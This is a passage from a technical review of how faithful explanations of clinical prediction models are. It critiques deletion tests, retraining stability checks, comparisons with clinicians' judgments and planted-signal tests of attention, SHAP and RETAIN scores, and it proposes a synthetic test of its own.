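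The pattern of missing codes can also reveal the outcome. Suppose the explanation ranks hypertension first for patients at high risk and a vaccination first for everyone else. When researchers remove the top-ranked code from each record, the new model can identify the high-risk patients by which code is missing. It can therefore predict well even without the inputs that mattered most.

A small fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a ranking. A large fall shows that the removed inputs held information about the outcome that the new model could not replace, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is faithful. A ranking from a good logistic regression could cause the same fall without describing the original network at all.

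### Stroke patients in intensive care

*Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks* (Feng, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) reports a deletion test on attention weights from a clinical model. The researchers started with 2,089 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, all for patients with bleeding in the brain. Death occurred in 14% of the stays, and the researchers discarded survivors until 614 stays remained, half of them deaths. Their transformer used seven vital signs from the first 24 hours and 196 other features to predict death between the second and seventh days. One attention layer combined the features, and the researchers used its weights as importance scores.

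One study replaced the highest-ranked features with random values and measured how far performance fell, which it called Fidelity⁺. It then did the same with the lowest-ranked features to get Fidelity⁻. Replacing these should have little effect. Fidelity⁺ is a version of comprehensiveness. Fidelity⁻ resembles sufficiency, but it removes only the least important features instead of everything outside the top group.

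| Model | Ranking | AUROC fall, top features | Probability fall, top features | AUROC fall, bottom features | Probability fall, bottom features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Size of coefficient | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network | SHAP | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
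| Transformer | SHAP | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Feng and colleagues claim that attention outperforms SHAP, but they compare attention on the transformer with SHAP on the other two models. A larger fall in probability could therefore mean that the transformer is more sensitive to random values. The claim also fails on one of their measures, because replacing the top SHAP features of the logistic regression lowered the probability by 0.40, compared with 0.25 for attention.

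On the transformer itself, SHAP was better at finding important features by both AUROC and probability. Attention did slightly better on the area under the precision–recall curve, which fell by 0.09, compared with 0.07 for SHAP. Attention was also better at finding unimportant features, most clearly on the probability, which didn't change when the researchers replaced the features with the lowest attention weights. This result is useful because the model recomputes attention weights after each replacement, so a random value could have drawn more attention to its feature. Feng and colleagues say more modestly in their discussion that attention performs similarly to other methods, which fits these numbers better.

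Even SHAP's lead in finding important features is doubtful. Replacing the top-ranked features lowered the transformer's AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.49 with attention and 0.45 with SHAP, no better than guessing. Both replacements removed essentially everything that let the model order the patients correctly, so the larger fall with SHAP is weak evidence that its ranking was better. Replacing fewer features might have separated the two methods, but the paper doesn't report how many it replaced.

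The replacements also created impossible patient records. The 196 features include the minimum, maximum, median and mean of each laboratory result. Replacing only the maximum with a random value can put it below the minimum, which never happens in the training data.

The test data were probably not balanced. If half the test patients had died, an AUROC of 0.85 would limit the area under the precision–recall curve to about 0.92, but the paper reports 0.97. The AUROC doesn't depend on the share of deaths, so drops in it are easier to interpret than drops in the precision–recall area.

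### Explanations tested on different models

*This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) also compares explanations across models in this way. Its model predicts diagnoses from admission notes by comparing them with typical earlier patients, and it uses attention to highlight relevant words. When the researchers masked the highlighted words step by step, performance fell faster than it did with four other explanation methods. They conclude that this proves their highlights are more faithful.

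However, they applied the other four methods to PubMedBERT, a different model, and their own model may just cope less well with masked words. Running the four methods on the prototype model would have been the right comparison. They also limited the test to sepsis, pneumonia and bleeding in the brain because of computing time.

Wang, Cheng and Suo (2025), in *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series*, zeroed the 15% of inputs ranked highest by each model's own explanation. On heart-rhythm recordings, the AUROC fell by 23% for their model and by 9% for SHAP, the next best method. Here too, the gap reflects both the quality of the explanation and the fragility of the model. Removing random inputs lowered the AUROC by 4.6%, but removing those ranked highest by TimeX, a method designed for time series, lowered it by only 2.4%. Without the random baseline, a reader might have taken that 2.4%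 drop as evidence that TimeX's ranking worked.

### The PyHealth benchmark

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, published in March 2026, avoids this difficulty by comparing several explanations of the same model. Meng and colleagues had evaluated explanations on MIMIC-IV in 2022, and Brankovic and colleagues had published a benchmark in 2024 whose title describes popular methods as "untrustworthy but could be useful". According to the 2026 paper, neither study compared methods across both models and tasks, and neither released its code.

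The new benchmark covers prediction of death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis on MIMIC-IV. For each task, the researchers trained three models on diagnosis codes and laboratory results: StageNet (a recurrent network), StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer) and a transformer. They explained about 1,000 randomly selected samples with six methods and ranked inputs at random as a baseline.

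This report has already described five of the six methods: gradient-weighted attention, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and GIM. The sixth, DeepLIFT, passes differences from a reference input back through the network layer by layer. Gradient-weighted attention needs an attention layer, so it could be tested on only six pairs.

| Method | Beat random | Beat integrated gradients | Beat gradient-weighted attention |
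|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – | 2 of 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |

The clearest result is that some popular methods can't be trusted without a check. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random ranking in three of nine pairs, and GIM did worse in two. All three of DeepLIFT's failures were on models with attention. LIME's settings may have hurt its results, because it fit its linear model for each sample to only 200 altered inputs.

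The evidence that gradient-weighted attention is more faithful than integrated gradients is much weaker. If the two methods were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win on at least four of the six pairs about a third of the time by chance. The pairs also share data and model designs, so they aren't six independent tests. The fifteenfold difference in speed is more convincing.

The wins depend on how the benchmark defines its measures. It defines sufficiency as the fall in probability after removing the features that a method rates as irrelevant. This is the usual sufficiency if those are all the features outside the top group. If they are only the lowest-ranked ones, the test is easier and matches the stroke study's Fidelity⁻. The paper doesn't specify which of these sets it removes or what replaces a removed input.

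To decide who wins, the researchers combine the two measures:

$$\text{score} = \text{comprehensiveness} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

This formula can favor a ranking with a serious weakness. A ranking with a comprehensiveness of 0.30 and a sufficiency of 0.60 scores 0.12, while one with a comprehensiveness of 0.11 and a perfect sufficiency of 0 scores 0.11. The first ranking scores higher even though keeping only its top inputs lowers the probability by 0.60. When comprehensiveness is negative, a worse sufficiency even improves the score. With a comprehensiveness of −0.10, for instance, raising sufficiency from 0 to 0.50 raises the score from −0.10 to −0.05. Reporting wins separately for each measure would avoid both problems.

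The results for two tasks need further caution. The transformer predicted length of stay with an accuracy of 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet, and the researchers suspect that this poor training explains why gradient-weighted attention did poorly on this task. Ketoacidosis is so rare in the data that the models reached accuracies above 99% with F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.17, so almost all randomly selected samples must be patients without it. If the test tracks the probability of the predicted class, its results for this task mostly concern why the model predicts no ketoacidosis, which doctors rarely want explained.

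The abstract concludes that attention "when leveraged properly" is an efficient way to explain predictions faithfully. This conclusion doesn't support displaying attention weights, because **the benchmark tested neither raw attention weights nor RETAIN's contribution scores**. Raw weights lack the information that the gradient adds.

The benchmark's results may not carry over to the sums of each visit's contribution scores in RETAIN, even though gradient-weighted attention in RETAIN largely amounts to those sums. StageAttn and the transformer apply attention after other layers have mixed the inputs, and RETAIN doesn't. The results for RETAIN could be better or worse, and someone would have to run the test to find out.

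The researchers also suggest adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret. Their results give only a modest reason to do so, because integrated gradients outperformed random ranking in every pair, including those without attention. The main benefit would be shorter running times.

### Deletion tests that list RETAIN

Two studies of intensive care data include RETAIN in their deletion results, and it did badly in both. Tonekaboni and colleagues predicted death from 28 vital signs and laboratory measurements taken hourly over 48 hours. For patients whose predicted risk had changed sharply, they removed the 50 highest-ranked of each patient's 1,344 measurements. The AUROC fell by 0.032 with RETAIN's ranking and by 0.056 to 0.133 with those of the other seven methods. When they instead removed the measurements with scores in the top 5% overall, RETAIN again had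 the smallest fall, 0.020.

In Enguehard's test on MIMIC-III, RETAIN had the lowest comprehensiveness of the nine methods, whether removed inputs were replaced with the patient's own average (−0.004) or with zeros (−0.008). The negative values mean that removing the inputs RETAIN scored highest slightly raised the average prediction.

These numbers provide little evidence about whether RETAIN's scores are faithful to RETAIN. Enguehard states that he wanted to explain a one-layer recurrent network, but RETAIN computes scores only for its own predictions. His test therefore shows how well RETAIN's scores explain a different network, and scores that are perfectly faithful to RETAIN could fail it.

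Tonekaboni and colleagues likewise describe their test as removing observations from a separate recurrent network. If they also did this for RETAIN, its result has the same problem. The falls for RETAIN also varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.019. The results for hospital data include no random ranking for comparison.

Enguehard's numbers are hard to use even for the methods that did explain his network. Replacing 20% of the inputs with the patient's own average changed the average probability by less than 0.004 for every method except his own. His method learns its masks by hiding as much of the input as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. Sufficiency measures nearly the same thing, so his method's advantage in the test comes partly from how it learns its masks.

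RETAIN's ranking may also be unstable when many scores are close together. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) reports that RETAIN's scores on intensive care data changed smoothly over time but covered only a narrow range. If hundreds of inputs have almost the same score, tiny differences determine which ones are in the top 20%, and a deletion test removes those inputs even though some scored barely higher than the ones it keeps.

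There seems to be no published test that ranks medical codes by RETAIN's or INPREM's contribution scores, removes the high-scoring ones and reruns the same trained model. *Chain-of-Influence* masked features in a different clinical attention model. Its test comes closer than the two intensive care studies because it tests a model against that model's own scores.

The missing test should compare RETAIN's scores with a ranking by date as well as a random one. When Enguehard masked the last 12 of the 48 hours, all of his network's positive predictions became negative, while masking early hours had little effect. Ranking inputs by recency, without using the model, would probably have done well on his data. In the published heart failure example, RETAIN's scores were also highest at recent visits. If they do no better than a list of the patient's latest codes, a good deletion result would show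 only that recent codes matter to the model.

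## Do retraining, medical knowledge and planted signals confirm the scores?

No one has yet run that deletion test on RETAIN, so the evidence about attention scores has to come partly from less direct checks. Researchers can retrain a model and see whether its scores stay the same, compare the scores with what doctors already know, or train a model on synthetic records whose outcome depends on inputs the researchers chose.

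### Ten models of diabetes in Korea

In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained attention models to recognize diabetes among 33,065 people in a Korean national health survey. The data include 127 variables for each person, such as age, fasting glucose and amount of walking, but no sequence of visits. Each model gives every variable an attention weight, and the weights sum to 1.

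The researchers divided the people into ten groups, called folds, and trained ten models, each leaving out a different fold. Any two training sets had eight ninths of their people in common. They did this for four model designs, which used either one set of attention weights or a combination of twenty sets. Two of the designs also model uncertainty by computing a mean and a variance for each raw attention score and drawing the score at random from that distribution.

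| Design | AUROC | Mean correlation of weights between folds | Concentration of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.948 | 0.01 | 0.236 |
| Twenty sets | 0.968 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| One set, with uncertainty | 0.965 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Twenty sets, with uncertainty | 0.976 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 if one variable has all the weight and 0.008 if all 127 variables have the same weight.

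Without uncertainty modeling, the models predicted well, but their weights had almost nothing in common across folds. Four or five equally weighted variables would produce an index of 0.236, so each single-set model concentrated on a few variables, but on different ones in each fold. The top variable in a typical fold must have had a weight of at least 0.236, yet the largest weight after averaging the folds was 0.06, so the averaged list doesn't describe any of the ten models.

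The correlation of 0.99 is weak evidence that uncertainty modeling succeeded, because those weights were nearly uniform. Walking had a weight of 0.050, the next variable 0.017, and most of the others must have been close to 0.008. With weights like these, a high correlation mainly means that every fold put walking first. Kim and colleagues attribute the flat weights to a term in the training objective that pulls the raw scores toward zero. If that pull were strong enough, every variable would get the same weight in every fold, and the explanation would be perfectly stable but uninformative about the model.

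### Why retrained scores can differ and still be faithful

Retraining could produce either of the two networks that make identical predictions from kidney disease and a diuretic but credit different codes. Each network's scores would correctly describe its own final sum, so the disagreement wouldn't make either set of scores false.

Researchers can learn more by also comparing deletion effects between runs. In this example, the effects are 2 for both codes in both networks. If the deletion effects agree but the scores don't, the networks depend on the record in the same way and differ only in which code gets the credit. If the deletion effects differ too, retraining has changed how the model uses the record.

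Retraining can also change the prediction for a particular patient. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures how widely a patient's predicted risk ranges over repeated retrainings and how often the recommendation flips. On simulated data and a clinical dataset, models with similar overall performance could differ substantially in the stability of their individual predictions, and a patient's risk often varied more under more flexible models. RETAIN's scores and bias add up to the logit, so when a patient's logit changes, at least one of them must change too. A fair test of the scores would therefore look at patients whose predicted risk stayed about the same.

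Some explanation methods add randomness of their own. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used data from four online courses and varied the random starting points of the model and the explanation method separately. The importance scores varied much more when the model changed. But *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) found considerable variation even with a fixed model that predicts death in MIMIC-III. Its method explains predictions using 1,280 learned "concepts". When the researchers relearned the concepts from a different starting point, one version's ranking recovered the other's top 64 with a score of 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.07. RETAIN calculates its scores from the trained network with a fixed formula, so all their variation comes from the network.

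Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may reduce that variation. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared retrained copies of GPT-like models and found that weight decay made their attention substantially more stable. This result from language models may not carry over to RETAIN, but it would be easy to test by extending RETAIN's penalty to its two recurrent networks, which Choi and colleagues exempted.

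Stable scores can also be wrong. If ten retrained networks all worked like the toy patient's, code C would score 0 in every one, even though deleting it would raise the logit by 1.

### The missing glucose

Kim and colleagues kept fasting glucose among the inputs because doctors use it to diagnose diabetes and a good importance measure should rank it highly. Fasting glucose was not among the top six variables for any of the four designs. The attention lists instead included walking, flu vaccination and home ownership.

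For comparison, the researchers ranked the variables by effect size, which is how much each differs between people with and without diabetes. The top six were age, fasting glucose, HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months), two survey weights and urine glucose. None of these appeared in any of the attention lists, and a regression over all the variables showed no association between attention and effect size.

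This comparison tests whether attention agrees with population statistics. Each effect size measures one variable on its own, but a network uses variables together. If HbA1c and fasting glucose carry much the same information, a network may rely on only one of them, and a faithful explanation should then rank the other low. A program that printed the effect sizes without using the network at all would pass this test perfectly. The researchers would have had to change people's glucose values and rerun the models to learn whether the models used glucose.

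The treatment of missing data weakens even the comparison with statistics. Kim and colleagues coded missing values as 99,999 and scaled all other values to between 0 and 1. By their description, the model multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the products. With equal weights, a missing value would add 787 to the sum, while a recorded value could add at most 0.008. The average person had about 13 missing values. To keep these from dominating the sum, the network would have to give them weights very close to zero. A variable's average weight would therefore depend partly on how often it was missing.

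The same coding could explain some of the instability between folds. If the layer that computes the raw attention scores also receives 99,999 as an input, its outputs can become very large, and softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one variable.

But the description can't be complete. Sums of positive weights times values that are never negative would give everyone a probability of at least 0.5. The reported Brier scores (the average squared errors of the predicted probabilities) were below 0.02, so most people without diabetes must have received probabilities far below 0.5. The models must therefore include another step, which might also limit the damage from the missing values.

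The effect sizes also look doubtful. Fasting glucose had an effect size of 1.214 and HbA1c one of −1.014, although both are higher in people with diabetes. The sign for HbA1c would flip if the researchers left the 99,999s in the averages and people without diabetes were more likely to lack an HbA1c result. The ranking also mixes a measure for numerical variables with a measure for categories, and the two have different ranges. The two survey weights on the list only correct for how the survey sampled households. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is not robust. Given the many problems on both sides of the comparison, the mismatch is weak evidence that attention conflicts with medical knowledge.

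### Uncertainty-aware attention and clinicians' choices

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, added uncertainty to RETAIN itself. Instead of a single raw score $e_j$ for visit $j$, the network computes a mean and a standard deviation from the record and draws the score:

$$e_j \sim \mathcal N(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

It treats the raw values behind the coordinate weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ in the same way. Softmax and tanh then turn the draws into attention weights, and the contribution score formula stays the same. Repeating the draw gives a range for every score. Like INPREM's uncertainty estimates, this range describes one trained network, so it can be narrow even if retraining would change the score completely.

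To check the attention, Heo and colleagues asked clinicians which variables were meaningful in the records of a small group of intensive care patients. RETAIN's attention selected 75% of the variables that the clinicians chose and left out 68% of the others. The uncertainty-aware version reached 87% and 82%. Heo and colleagues call these interpretations more accurate, but the clinicians judged the patients' records, not the networks. The percentages therefore don't show whether the new version relies on more sensible variables, which would be an improvement in the model, or whether its attention more accurately reflects the variables it relies on.

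The same ambiguity affects Heo and colleagues' example patient, who had just gone onto a ventilator and become less conscious. The new model attended to both changes, while RETAIN attended to blood pressures within the normal range. Heo and colleagues suggest that RETAIN had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental patterns in the training data. If so, its attention may have faithfully revealed a real fault in the model.

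Heo and colleagues also added random noise to some of the data. They report that the new model "captures" 86% of the noisy features, compared with 59% for RETAIN, using an attention weight of 0.01 as the cutoff. This is closer to a test with a known answer, because they knew where the noise was. But the noise did not lower either model's AUROC (RETAIN scored 0.769 with it and 0.765 without), so it may have been too mild to make the features useless. In that case, a faithful score could still have given those features some weight.

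### PredictPTB and RETAIN on the same patient

*PredictPTB* (AlSaad, Malluhi and Boughorbel, 2022) simplifies RETAIN by removing the visit weights and keeping only the coordinate weights, so its contribution score is RETAIN's without the factor $\alpha_j$. The study used records of 222,436 deliveries to predict preterm birth. One month before delivery, the simplified model had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.795 for RETAIN.

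Without softmax, raising one visit's weight no longer lowers the others, which removes the cause of the error in the toy patient. But the recurrent network processes the record in both directions, so deleting one code can still change the coordinate weights of every visit.

The published scores may not add up to the logit either. The model, as described, applies a non-linear function to each visit's embedding, but the derivation of the scores omits it. Suppose two codes have the values 1 and −3 in one coordinate, and the function replaces negative sums with 0. The visit then contributes nothing through that coordinate, but the formula still gives the two codes scores based on 1 and −3.

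AlSaad and colleagues compared the visits that two models, PredictPTB and RETAIN, ranked highest for one patient. PredictPTB's top-ranked visits took place a month before the delivery and had codes for anxiety and a throat infection. RETAIN's were from 2013 and 2014 and had codes for a positive pregnancy test, contraception and vaginitis. The researchers considered PredictPTB's ranking more clinically relevant because published studies link anxiety and respiratory infections to preterm birth.

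This preference is medically reasonable, but it concerns two different networks, and RETAIN may really have used the old visits, for example as a sign of an earlier pregnancy. Deleting those visits and rerunning RETAIN would have shown whether it used them for this patient. Old visits can also be relevant, and for another patient the researchers praise PredictPTB for finding a preterm delivery two years earlier.

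Smoothness over time alone is also no evidence that scores are faithful, though it may make them look more sensible. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* examined 14 methods on two intensive care patients. It faults several methods because their scores changed sharply within five minutes, although the patient's condition was unlikely to change that fast. But a network's output can change sharply when the patient's condition doesn't, and faithful scores would then have to change too.

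### Synthetic data with a known answer

In a planted-signal test, researchers invent a rule, generate records that follow it, and check whether the scores pick out the inputs in the rule. The researchers don't have to guess which inputs matter. But the scores describe the trained model, which may not have learned the rule, so faithful scores could still fail the test.

Explanations can stay consistent across retraining when the task follows a simple rule. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) repeatedly trained language models on a task that a single word decides. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave high relevance only to that word, and the explanations were almost identical between runs. Shuffling the words in each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable.

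Tonekaboni and colleagues included RETAIN in three such tests, each with three measurements that change over time. In the spike data, the label switches to 1 at the first spike in one of the measurements. In the state data, a hidden state determines which measurement affects the label. The switch-feature data have three such states. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, repeated the state test with a different definition of the right answer and reported precision and recall averaged over all possible cutoffs instead of AUROC. In the table, AUROC is the probability that a score ranks an important measurement above an unimportant one.

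| Data | Measure | RETAIN | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | AUROC | 0.249 | 0.926–0.968 |
| State, first version | AUROC | 0.510 | 0.482–0.798 |
| Switch-feature | AUROC | 0.521 | 0.506–0.720 |
| State, second version | Precision | 0.42 | 0.44–0.88 |
| State, second version | Recall | 0.51 | 0.20–0.78 |

RETAIN failed clearly on the spike data. Its AUROC was below 0.5, which means that it usually ranked the decisive spike below other measurements. The result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.168. On the state and switch-feature data, RETAIN and most of the other methods were close to chance.

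Results on the two versions of the state test depend heavily on the answer key. The label depends on one measurement at every moment, but Tonekaboni and colleagues count that measurement as important only when the state changes. They say that attention methods find the right measurement but lose points because they keep marking it as important. Crabbé and van der Schaar count it as important throughout, which fits the rule for the label better. Tonekaboni and colleagues had introduced a method called FIT, which scored highest on the first version. With Crabbé and van der Schaar's key, its precision was 0.44, almost as low as RETAIN's 0.42. Choosing measurements at random would give about 0.33.

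Neither paper shows that RETAIN's scores misdescribe RETAIN. Tonekaboni and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for the recurrent network they trained on the spike data, but RETAIN's scores explain its own predictions, not that network's. If RETAIN hadn't learned the spike rule, its scores could be faithful and still miss the spike. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this problem in another experiment by replacing the trained network with a known formula, but RETAIN can't be included in that experiment. An equivalent test for RETAIN would use a network with weights set by hand, like the one for the toy patient.

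No newer planted-signal test of RETAIN seems to exist. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) provides 1,268 synthetic patients with long records and verified answers to clinical tasks. Those answers are about the patients, not which inputs a model uses. But planting a signal in such records could make a more realistic test than one with three random measurements.

### Scores from a network with random weights

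Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different check in 2018. Researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, and recompute the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Tonekaboni and colleagues applied this check to FIT and concluded that it passed, because its ranking became less and less like the original as they randomized more of the network.

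RETAIN's contribution score should easily pass the randomization test, because its formula multiplies the visit weight, the coordinate weights, the embedding and the output weights, and randomizing any of them changes the score. Researchers would have to compare only the codes the patient has. With three codes per visit out of 615, more than 99% of the cells in the table are 0 both before and after randomization, which could make two unrelated tables look similar.

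Passing the randomization test would not reveal the error in the toy patient. Suppose we randomize only the network that computes the visit weights, and both visits happen to get a weight of 0.5 for every record. Code A's score changes from 1 to 2, so the explanation responds to the randomization. Code C's score is 0 before and after, so it can't reflect C's loss of influence. C's deletion effect goes from −1 to 0 because the visit weights no longer depend on it.

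### A planted code that acts only through attention

None of the published tests plants an input that affects the prediction only by changing the attention weights. For RETAIN this is the most important case, because Choi and colleagues put the model's sophistication into computing the attention and kept the rest simple. A suitable test could extend the toy patient's rule to many synthetic records:

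1. Generate 50,000 records with several visits each and about three background codes per visit. Add code A to an early visit in a random half of the records. Add code C to a late visit in another random half, and do the same with a decoy code D. Background codes remain at each visit, so deleting A, C or D never leaves an empty visit.
2. Draw the outcomes from the logit $-2 + 2a - ac$, where $a$ and $c$ are 1 if the record contains A and C. The decoy has no effect.
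3. Block the direct route for C and D. Give each its own coordinate in the embedding, set its other coordinates to zero, and fix the output weights for these two coordinates at zero during training.
4. Train RETAIN from ten random starting points. Keep only the networks whose deletion effects on new records are close to the planted ones, so that a network that never learned the rule doesn't count against the scores.

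For a record with all three codes, a network that has learned the rule should give these results, provided that its bias is −2 and the background codes score 0:

| Code | Contribution score | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −1 |
| D (decoy) | 0 | 0 |

A method passes if it gives C a clearly negative score and D a score near zero. RETAIN's contribution score can't pass, because step 3 forces both C and D to score 0. The test can still be used to compare other methods on the same networks. Shapley values and integrated gradients should pass, since both gave C a negative score in the toy patient.

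To find out how often the problem arises without being forced, researchers would repeat the experiment without step 3 and divide C's score by its deletion effect in each network. A ratio near 1 means the score captures C's effect, and a ratio near 0 means almost all of the effect passes through the weights of other codes.

They should also run a version with C before A. RETAIN reads records backward, so the coordinate weights at C's visit can depend on A only if A comes later. C can then get its own negative score when A is present. If C comes after A, the network will probably learn to reduce A's score instead and leave C's near zero. The same planted rule could therefore give C a score near −1 in one version and near 0 in the other, although deleting C would raise the logit by 1 in both.
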